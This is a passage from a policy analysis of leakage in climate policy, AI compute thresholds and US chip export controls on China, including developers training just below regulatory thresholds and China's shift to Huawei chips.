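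Carbon leakage is higher in small, open economies. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) estimates about 70% for a Danish carbon tax. California is also exposed because it can import electricity from neighbouring states. Chen and colleagues report estimates of 45% and 42% for its permit scheme. The 42% estimate comes from Daubanes and colleagues, who add that the switch from coal to gas in the United States coincided with higher coal exports and greater gas production worldwide. Counting those increases could push total leakage above 100%, though that is not a measured result.

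Chen and colleagues also cite two studies, by Kurz and by Zhang and colleagues, of permit schemes that apply only to companies above a certain threshold. Both show resources moving to companies below the threshold, which pollute more. These schemes are the closest parallel to a compute threshold in the climate literature. The studies confirm that the less governed option can also be the more polluting one, but they don't show that total emissions rose.

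Perino and colleagues look at policies that a single country adopts for an industry already under the EU's permit scheme. Part of the benefit may leak to other countries in the scheme. More may disappear in the permit market, because when one country needs fewer permits, the price falls and others buy them. Economists call this the waterbed effect, since pushing down in one place raises the surface in another. The two combine as follows:

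net cut = domestic cut × (1 − carbon leakage) × (1 − waterbed effect)

van Benthem, Perino and Ritz (2025), in *Has Europe's Emissions Trading Scheme Taken Away a Country's Ability to Reduce*, give the example of a country that cuts 100 tonnes by closing coal plants. If a third of that leaks and the waterbed effect is 50%, total emissions fall by only 33 tonnes. Under a completely fixed cap, the waterbed effect would be 100% and the policy would achieve nothing, though it would do no harm either.

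The EU's cap is no longer completely fixed, and Perino and colleagues put the waterbed effect at 21% for 2020. Their figures imply these offsets for that year:

| Policy | Carbon leakage | Total offset, including the waterbed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch minimum carbon price for electricity | 85% | 88% |
| German exit from coal power | 55% | 64% |
| Dutch air travel tax | 50% | 60% |
| German support for renewable power | −50% | −19% |
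| Hypothetical minimum carbon price, with imports twice as dirty | 133% | 126% |

Only the hypothetical policy raises total emissions. The Dutch minimum price achieves almost nothing, because the Netherlands is small and well connected to its neighbours' power grids. The air tax, which the Netherlands introduced in July 2008 and abolished a year later, is the only case in the table where people could observe the leakage. Amsterdam's main airport lost nearly two million passengers, and about a million more Dutch travellers flew from airports abroad. That 50% is based on passenger numbers, so it would match the leakage of emissions only if the flights were equally polluting.

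German support for renewables has a negative offset, meaning it cut total emissions by more than it cut Germany's own. The extra wind and solar power lowered electricity prices, so foreign coal and gas plants sold less. Unlike the restrictions in the table, which leave a gap in the market that someone else can fill, a subsidy for a clean alternative takes customers away from every dirty supplier.

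### Announcing a rule in advance

The offset exceeds 100% in one well-studied case, when a government announces a policy years before it takes effect. This case does not depend on dirtier foreign producers.

Companies in the EU's emissions trading scheme can save unused permits for later. Since 2019, the EU has put some of the permits due for auction into a reserve when companies hold more than 833 million, and since 2023 it has cancelled permits when the reserve grows too large. The overall cap therefore depends on how many permits companies save. If a government announces that it will close coal plants in 20 years, companies expect permits to be cheap by then and have less reason to save them. They emit more now, the EU cancels fewer permits, and total emissions over the life of the scheme can rise.

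Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2020), in *An Endogenous Emission Cap Produces a Green Paradox*, show this first with only two periods, in which

total emissions = permits issued − (cancellation rate × permits saved)

Suppose the cancellation rate is 50% and emissions respond equally to the permit price in both periods. A policy announced in the first period will cut emissions by one tonne in the second. The permit price falls in both periods, which adds two-thirds of a tonne to emissions in each. Second-period emissions therefore fall by only a third of a tonne, while first-period emissions rise by two-thirds. This leaves companies with two-thirds of a tonne less in saved permits, so the EU cancels a third of a tonne less. Total emissions end up a third of a tonne higher than without the policy, an offset of 133%.

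The effect is larger in their year-by-year model of the EU scheme. If the government announces a policy in 2020 that cuts emissions by one million tonnes that year, total emissions fall by 0.97 million tonnes. If it announces the policy in 2020 but the cut comes in 2048 or later, total emissions rise by 0.86 million tonnes, an offset of 186%. Bruninx and Ovaere (2022), in *COVID-19, Green Deal and recovery plan permanently change emissions and prices*, simulated changes the European Commission had proposed to the scheme and found that announcing a late cut early could add as much as 2.36 tonnes for every tonne cut.

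These results come from models, and Gerlagh and colleagues say theirs is not a forecast. But the rule that causes the problem is still in place. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) reports a provisional agreement to keep cancelling permits and raise the reserve's threshold from 400 million to 700 million.

An announcement backfires in the EU because a separate rule cancels permits based on what companies do before the announced policy takes effect. In the two-period model, if the EU cancelled no permits, the policy would change when companies emit but not their total emissions. Compute limits have no comparable mechanism, so the EU figures don't apply to them.

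But developers can still act before a limit begins. A company that expects a cap may bring a training run forward, and one that expects a chip limit may buy chips early. The condition for a cap applies here too, with the period before the start date counted as outside the rule. L is the share of the restricted activity that companies bring forward, and k is the risk of doing it early compared with doing it later under the rule. A rushed run might raise k by skipping tests or by taking place before researchers have developed good safeguards. But if companies brought forward only half of the activity, doing it early would have to be more than twice as risky for the announcement to cancel out the benefit of the cap.

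Gerlagh and colleagues recommend that a government reduce the supply of permits when it announces a future policy. The equivalent for a compute cap would be to apply it to every training run that starts after the announcement, which would leave developers no time to rush to start runs before the cap took effect.

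## Do reporting thresholds push developers to train below the line?

A company planning a training run slightly above a reporting threshold can avoid the duties by making the run slightly smaller. That is worth doing only if complying would be a greater burden than losing some capability, and only if the smaller model is exempt.

### What crossing the line costs

A developer that stays below 10^25 FLOP still has duties under the EU's AI Act, because Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to meet transparency and copyright rules. The legal analysis *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that only providers of models with systemic risk must also meet substantial risk-management duties. Crossing the line therefore adds mainly the cost of testing and safeguards.

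The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the line. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that developers typically know this one to three weeks before starting the final pre-training run, the longest stage of training. A developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply until the Commission agrees.

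California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold ten times higher:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Duties begin | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year, for the fullest duties | Over $500 million a year |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
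| Largest fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under SB 53, any developer that crosses 10^26 FLOP must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Only a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Crossing the threshold therefore adds little work for a start-up and a good deal more for a large company.

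The Commission's 2021 cost estimate for its original AI proposal doesn't cover the duties for large models, because lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later, after ChatGPT and similar models appeared, according to the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025). Suppose the duties keep ten specialists busy for a year at $500,000 each, or $5 million in all. Training a 10^25 FLOP model costs tens of millions of dollars, and training the most advanced models costs hundreds of millions, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The duties would then add about a sixth to the cost of a $30 million run, but less than 2% to the cost of a $300 million run. They would add less to the cost of a company's second model, because the company would already have the staff and procedures.

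### Who would gain from training less

Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The last tenth of the compute seemed just about worth paying for, so the developer loses very little by leaving it out, and saves the $5 million. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to give up 80% of its compute to save the same amount, and would get a much weaker model.

Avoidance should therefore be common among models planned just above the threshold and rare among those planned far above it. If developers are avoiding the threshold, models should cluster just below 10^25 FLOP, with a gap just above. Economists look for the same pattern, called bunching, in reported incomes near a tax threshold.

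Bunching of this kind would make a new threshold less effective, but it wouldn't raise risk. A model trimmed to stay below the threshold is about as risky as it would have been with no threshold, so the public loses only the benefit of the tests. Adding duties to an existing threshold is riskier, because a developer who trims a model to avoid the new duties also escapes the old ones.

### What counts toward the total

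Developers can't stay below the EU's threshold simply by moving work out of the main training run. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts all computation meant to improve a model before its release, including pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another model).

Models built from other models are harder to count. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A company could take a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and train it with up to about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP more without taking on the duties, although the original developer would keep theirs.

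California's SB 53 counts the combined compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change the developer makes to an earlier model. It doesn't mention synthetic data. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that, unlike SB 53, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

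Pistillo and Villalobos list four ways to reach frontier capability while staying below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or let the finished model compute for longer on each answer. Better counting rules could cover the first three methods, but none of the three laws counts the computation used in the fourth. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. They also warn that every definition gives developers a reason to design something that technically complies but defeats the rule's purpose.

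### What the model counts show

By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It listed another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but couldn't rule out. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

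The leading developers have not kept their best models below either the 10^26 FLOP threshold or the EU's lower one. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on how favourable conditions are for AI investment. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and xAI would have had to cut that by 98% to get under the EU's threshold.

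The evidence on smaller developers is less clear. Epoch gives numerical estimates for 25 of its 33 models, and six of them lie between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. They include Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI, and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. Their developers could have stayed below the 10^25 threshold by cutting compute by less than a fifth, so if avoidance is common, models like these should be missing from the list. However, all six came out before the EU's duties began in August 2025. Inflection AI announced one of them, Inflection-2, in November 2023, before the EU's negotiators had agreed on the threshold.

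Some well-known models do fall just below the line. Epoch's examples include Llama-3 70B and Movie Gen, both from Meta, and Yi Lightning, from the Chinese company 01.AI. But Meta also trained a larger Llama model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which suggests it made the 70B version smaller to suit its users rather than to avoid European rules.

Epoch AI's compute estimates are too imprecise to show a modest cluster of models just below the line, even if one existed. Epoch considers its most reliable estimates accurate to within a factor of three, and its least reliable to within a factor of 30. A model it puts at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, with its highest confidence, could have taken between 3 × 10^24 and 2.7 × 10^25. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch estimates compute from test scores. In trials on models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one trial it put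 Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B above the line, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the model actually took 7.9 × 10^24.

No developer appears to have said publicly that it trained a smaller model, or withheld one, because of a compute threshold. The closest case is probably Meta, which announced in July 2024 that it would not release a multimodal model in the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, but its dispute with European authorities was about training on personal data.

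The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that avoidance is rare. A company that trims a run to escape safety tests has no reason to announce it, and regulators would struggle to detect it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, American and British schemes have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. The rules are also new, and developers planned many of the models now on the market before the Commission could fine anyone.

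Erben and colleagues suggest ways to look for avoidance directly. Regulators could require each developer to calculate its compute twice, once from the hardware and once from the model's size and data, and investigate if the results disagree. They could also investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, and protect employees who report violations. Unusually good performance may just mean that the developer has better methods, so that check could identify possible violations but not prove them.

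### Dangerous models that were never near the line

A model can also be dangerous even when it is so small that its developer never had to think about the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download, while the versions with 7 billion and 98 billion are available only through the developer's service, which filters requests for safety.

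Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing a pathogen and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and untested. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who think today's biological models are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria it must consider, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, mention biological sequences. This power should also deter developers from trimming their models to stay just under the line, since those models could still be designated. SB 53 has no equivalent. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to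 update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it.

But the Commission can use this power only on general-purpose models, and ESM3 may not qualify. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could decide that a model that can do a wide range of biological tasks is general enough, and then designate ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues see this as the easiest short-term remedy, preferably alongside revised guidelines. They also discuss amending the Act so that a model can be classed as a systemic risk without being general-purpose.

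Their argument relies on a compute figure that is probably wrong. They report that the smallest version of ESM3 was trained on 771 billion tokens using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put it well above 10^23. But at six operations per parameter per token, training its 1.4 billion parameters would take only 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The same calculation gives 4.5 × 10^23 for the 98-billion-parameter version, so the reported figure probably belongs to that one. If so, the version that anyone can download used less than a tenth of the EU's lower threshold, and dropping the language requirement alone would not bring it within the guidelines.

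President Biden's executive order dealt with this problem by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold would have covered the largest ESM3 model but not the one people can download.

### Is compute the wrong thing to measure?

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that compute predicts capability poorly and that capability predicts risk poorly, so a compute threshold will single out the wrong models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the argument for policymakers.

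Cohere attributes much of the recent progress in AI to cleaner data, better model designs and improvements made after the main training run, none of which necessarily needs more compute. It notes that Meta's Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, only about five times as much as Llama-3 8B, but that difference is still large enough to support the point. A developer who cut compute that much could move a model from well above a threshold to well below it.

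Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with aviation authorities' limits on obstacles near airports, where the measurement is directly related to the danger. With AI, the danger also depends on the training data, the safeguards and how people use the model. Cohere concludes that thresholds could encourage developers to game the number instead of reducing risk.

Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its claim that existing models were unlikely to meet current thresholds was true of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But it was already wrong in 2024 about the EU's threshold, which OpenAI had passed with GPT-4 in March 2023, by Epoch's estimate.

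Heim and Koessler give the usual reply, that a compute threshold only has to work as a first filter. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want governments to be able to replace the measure as well as update the number. Erben and colleagues argue that other measures do worse when a regulator needs a measure before a model is released. A first filter still works if some harmless models fall above the line, because the examination that follows will clear them.

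The reply is less convincing for models below the line, because nobody examines those. It is weakest against deliberate avoidance, since a developer who knows the threshold can stay just under it. The EU's power to designate smaller models partly addresses this, but the Commission first has to learn that a model deserves attention, and the developer has no duty to notify it.

### Would raising the EU's threshold help?

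Most of the pressure in Europe has been to loosen the rule. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

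In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025) published a set of studies to inform the decision. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Other studies in the set looked at different measures. One, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes combining scores from several standard ability tests and comparing the result with a reference model's. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend reserving the most expensive safety tests for models that are especially capable or that developers intend for high-risk uses.

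The Commission has been slow to decide whether to change the compute threshold. An internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, while work on the other criteria for systemic risk became a lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. In July, the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) to address a compliance burden "heavier than expected", but in September Ansari still listed 10^25 FLOP as the threshold in force.

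Raising a threshold lowers risk only if avoidance under the old threshold does more harm than compliance does good. There is no good evidence of much avoidance at 10^25 FLOP, so raising the threshold to 10^26 would directly remove safeguards from the models between the two. Only two of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch's list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. Both of Mistral's models on the list would be exempt.

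The exempt models would also be much more capable than models trained with the same compute were when the EU chose its threshold. If better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, as earlier estimates suggest, a training run of 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would achieve about as much as a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP in early 2023.

The best argument for a higher threshold is that the Commission can't examine every model above the current threshold. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, or about three to nine per staff member.

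Suppose there are 100 models above 10^25 FLOP, and the 20 above 10^26 are each five times as risky as the others. If each smaller model has a risk of 1, total risk is 180. Rules that reduce every model's risk by 5% lower the total by 9. If the smaller models are exempt, the rules have to reduce the risk of the remaining 20 by 9% to achieve the same reduction. This is possible, because the regulator would have five times as much staff time for each model. But developers carry out much of the required testing themselves, and more attention from the regulator won't necessarily make that testing nearly twice as effective.

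A higher EU threshold would also change which developers have a reason to avoid it. A company planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP can't realistically escape the EU's duties now, because it would have to cut its compute by more than nine-tenths. If the threshold were 10^26, a cut of about 17% would be enough, and it would also put the model outside the Californian and New York laws. The company would then drop safeguards that it now has to provide, even though its model would be close to the most advanced.

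Erben and colleagues also suggest a moving threshold, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. Based on Grok 4, that would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the fixed number they recommend. Developers would find such a threshold harder to plan around, because a rival could raise it by training a larger model. But each increase would also exempt models that are no less dangerous than before.

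## Chip limits and the move to other chips

American limits on chip sales to China have forced Chinese companies to switch chips several times since 2022. At first they bought weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the rules. More recently they have turned to Chinese chips, which American rules barely cover.

### The first rules and Nvidia's answers

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded both a processing performance score of 4,800 and a limit on interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the interconnect limit as 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Interconnect speed matters because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, which constantly have to share their results.

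Nvidia cut the A100's interconnect speed from 600 to 400 GB/s, kept its processing performance, and sold this version in China as the A800. It then slowed the interconnect of its newer H100 to make the H800. Neither chip needed an export licence. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before Washington blocked it, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes these rules, removed the interconnect test. Any data-centre chip that reached 4,800 now needed a licence, however slow its connection to other chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its products for China around the interconnect limit.

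The new rule also limited performance density:

performance density = processing performance score ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A chip that scored only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Otherwise a company could have split a powerful design into smaller chips that each scored below 4,800, and the buyer could have joined them. The A100 scores 4,992 and has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. Half an A100 would score 2,496 but have the same density, so it would still need a licence.

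Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) read the change as a warning to chip designers not to make powerful chips for China, because the rules would eventually cover them. Nvidia still made another, the H20. It scores about 2,400 on a large piece of silicon, so its density is about 2.9, less than half the limit.

### Why the H20 was weak at training and strong at inference

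The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, less than a sixth of the H100's rate. But none of the rules then in force limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its own memory. The H20 has more bandwidth than the H100, at 4,000 GB/s against 3,350.

In training, a chip reads a model's parameters and then uses them on thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic takes up most of the time. A developer would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100 for this work.

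A chip generates a model's answer one token at a time and has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. If a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, every token requires reading 70 gigabytes. An H20 can do that about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times. Each token also takes about 140 billion operations, but the H20 can do enough of them for some 2,000 tokens a second. The speed of reading memory is therefore the limit, and the H20 is about a fifth faster than the H100.

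That advantage shrinks when a company serves many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. Even so, the 2023 rule restricted training far more than inference. Developers were also getting more of their progress from models that compute for longer on each answer, which made chips like the H20 more valuable.

### From the H20 to rented chips

In December 2024 the United States restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most leading AI chips. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the restriction as countrywide. The restriction targeted Chinese chipmakers, who needed foreign memory to finish their own processors.

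In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 and for other chips that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect speed. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss as a result, according to ITIF (2025), a technology policy institute that opposed the restriction. The government later let sales resume.

In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials had previously refused licences for such chips by default. They now consider each application for a chip that scores below 21,000 for processing power and has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 scores more than three times the old limit of 4,800.

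Chinese companies could also use American chips without owning them, by renting time in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits this. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the amount at a combined score of 12 million, equivalent to about 2,400 A100s or 760 H200s. At full speed, 2,400 A100s would take five months to perform 10^25 FLOP.

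The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so a company can't avoid it by spreading the work over several sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for American companies there.

| Date | What the United States limited | What Chinese companies could turn to |
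|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Processing performance combined with interconnect speed | A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Processing performance alone, and performance density | H20 |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory | Stockpiled memory, slower memory |
| April 2025 | The H20 and chips with similar memory bandwidth or interconnect speed | Chinese chips, rented chips |
| January 2026 (loosening) | Processing performance and memory bandwidth, at higher levels and with conditions | H200 |
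| November 2026 | Computing power rented from data centres abroad | Chinese chips, smaller rentals |

With the A800, H800 and H20, the rule lost some of its effect but did not backfire. These chips were no more dangerous than the ones they replaced and were worse at some tasks. China ended up with less useful computing power than it would have had without the rule, though more than Washington intended.

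### How far China has moved to its own chips

Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company had about 95% before the controls. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) also cites the brokerage Bernstein, which put Nvidia and Huawei at about 40% each in 2025 and expected Nvidia to fall to about 8% in 2026. IDC's first-half figure for Nvidia is well above that forecast.

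Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in the half-year, 44% (about 530,000) fewer than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, which offset at most about half of Nvidia's fall, a gap that the market shares don't show. Alibaba's chip unit had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC follows increased their shipments.

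Chip counts can mislead because one H200 does as much arithmetic as six H20s. IDC doesn't say which Nvidia products it counted. If they were all H20s, Nvidia supplied the equivalent of about 110,000 H100s in the half-year, and Huawei supplied roughly three times as much computing power. If they were all H200s, Nvidia supplied about twice as much as Huawei.

### Memory and the stockpile

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly double its 2025 total. Based on processing performance scores, it estimates that Huawei's output will equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Nvidia's will equal 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

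Memory is what holds Huawei back at the moment. Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips shows how few of them Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory:

| Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, which a Chinese company could supply | 750,000 |
| Foreign memory, from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

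Huawei has designed its products around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory. One version of the Ascend 950 has slower memory and is meant for the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's request. A model can process all the words of a request together, so this stage relies more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth. Huawei saves its high-bandwidth memory for another version, which is better suited to generating the answer.

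Before the December 2024 restriction took effect, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that this was enough for one to two million Ascend chips, more than Huawei made in all of 2025, and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The stockpile delayed much of the memory limit's effect by about two years, so the recent growth in Huawei's output is a poor guide to how many chips it can make once the stockpile is gone.

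Huawei also got many of its processors from abroad. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire writes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024. A chip that IDC counts as Chinese may therefore contain a Taiwanese-made processor and Korean memory.

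### Training still depends on Nvidia

Chinese developers have found it easier to replace Nvidia in inference than in training. The Institute for Progress reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, trained its V3 and R1 models largely on Nvidia's H800s and H20s. DeepSeek then tried to train a successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

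Part of the reason is software. A large training run needs programs that keep thousands of chips supplied with data, and Epoch AI considers Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's. Huawei's software may improve as more developers use it and report problems. Huawei also connects many more chips into a single system than Nvidia does, which partly makes up for each chip being weaker. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese chips had passed half of the Chinese market by July 2026, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models.

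### Washington's limits and Beijing's

China's government also restricts purchases of Nvidia chips. 劉 (2026) reports in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* that Chinese companies need approval to import even the chips that the US government allows. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* adds that officials have encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly plan to cap the total number of advanced chips they may import.

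American limits alone can't easily explain why Nvidia's shipments in early 2026 were down 44% from a year earlier. For the first few months of 2025, Chinese companies could buy the H20 without a licence. A year later, they could apply to buy the much stronger H200. The licence conditions may have held up some sales, but ABC News reports that Beijing had already switched to promoting Chinese chips by the time President Trump agreed to H200 sales.

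If Chinese companies moved entirely from H20s to H200s, the computing power they bought from Nvidia would have more than tripled, even with 44% fewer chips. Without knowing which chips IDC counted, we can't say how much computing power Beijing's policy has kept out.

McGuire thinks Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips, since China was too short of computing power to turn any away. That explanation is harder to believe for the H200, because Beijing kept its import restrictions even after Washington offered this better chip. Beijing may still be holding out for something newer, or it may be willing to accept a shortage now to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers.

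Growth in Chinese chips caused by Beijing's restrictions counts as leakage only if the American limits prompted those restrictions. The evidence is mixed. China launched its main programme to build up its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip rule. But CSIS reports that Chinese customers were reluctant to buy local chips until the American limits made foreign supply look unreliable.

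### How much computing power has leaked?

For chips, the leakage rate is the Chinese computing power that exists because of the American limits, divided by the Nvidia computing power that China has gone without because of them. Nobody can observe either amount directly, but figures from Epoch AI, IDC and McGuire allow a rough estimate for 2026, in H100-equivalents.

For the Chinese computing power added by the limits, the middle case counts Huawei's whole output of 880,000. Assuming that Huawei would have made no AI chips without the limits biases this figure upward, while leaving out every other Chinese chipmaker biases it downward. The low case counts half of Huawei's output. The high case counts all of it and adds the output of the four other chipmakers with known shares, as if their chips were as powerful as Huawei's.

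**Nvidia computing power forgone.** McGuire reports that Nvidia got 20–25% of its revenue from China before the controls. If China had kept buying 20% of Nvidia's output, it would have received 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The low case uses 25%, and the high case uses 15% because demand in other countries has grown so much. The estimate then subtracts what China still buys. Doubling IDC's half-year figure gives 1.36 million chips, counted as H20s in the low and middle cases and as H200s in the high case.

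| Millions of H100-equivalents, 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese computing power added | 0.44 | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Nvidia computing power China would have bought | 5.75 | 4.60 | 3.45 |
| Nvidia computing power it still buys | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.36 |
| Nvidia computing power forgone | 5.52 | 4.37 | 2.09 |
| Leakage rate | 8% | 20% | 71% |

In the middle case, Chinese chips replace a fifth of the computing power that the limits removed. Under the condition for a cap, the limits would raise total risk only if computing power on Chinese chips were more than five times as risky as the same amount on Nvidia's. In the high case, the threshold is 1.4 times.

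The estimate is most sensitive to how much China would have bought. If China would have bought 10% of Nvidia's output, and the other assumptions of the high case held, the leakage rate would be about 157%. A rate above 100% is a reason to doubt the assumptions, since the limits alone shouldn't add more Chinese computing power than they removed. More likely, Beijing's industrial policy would have produced some of the added chips even without the limits.

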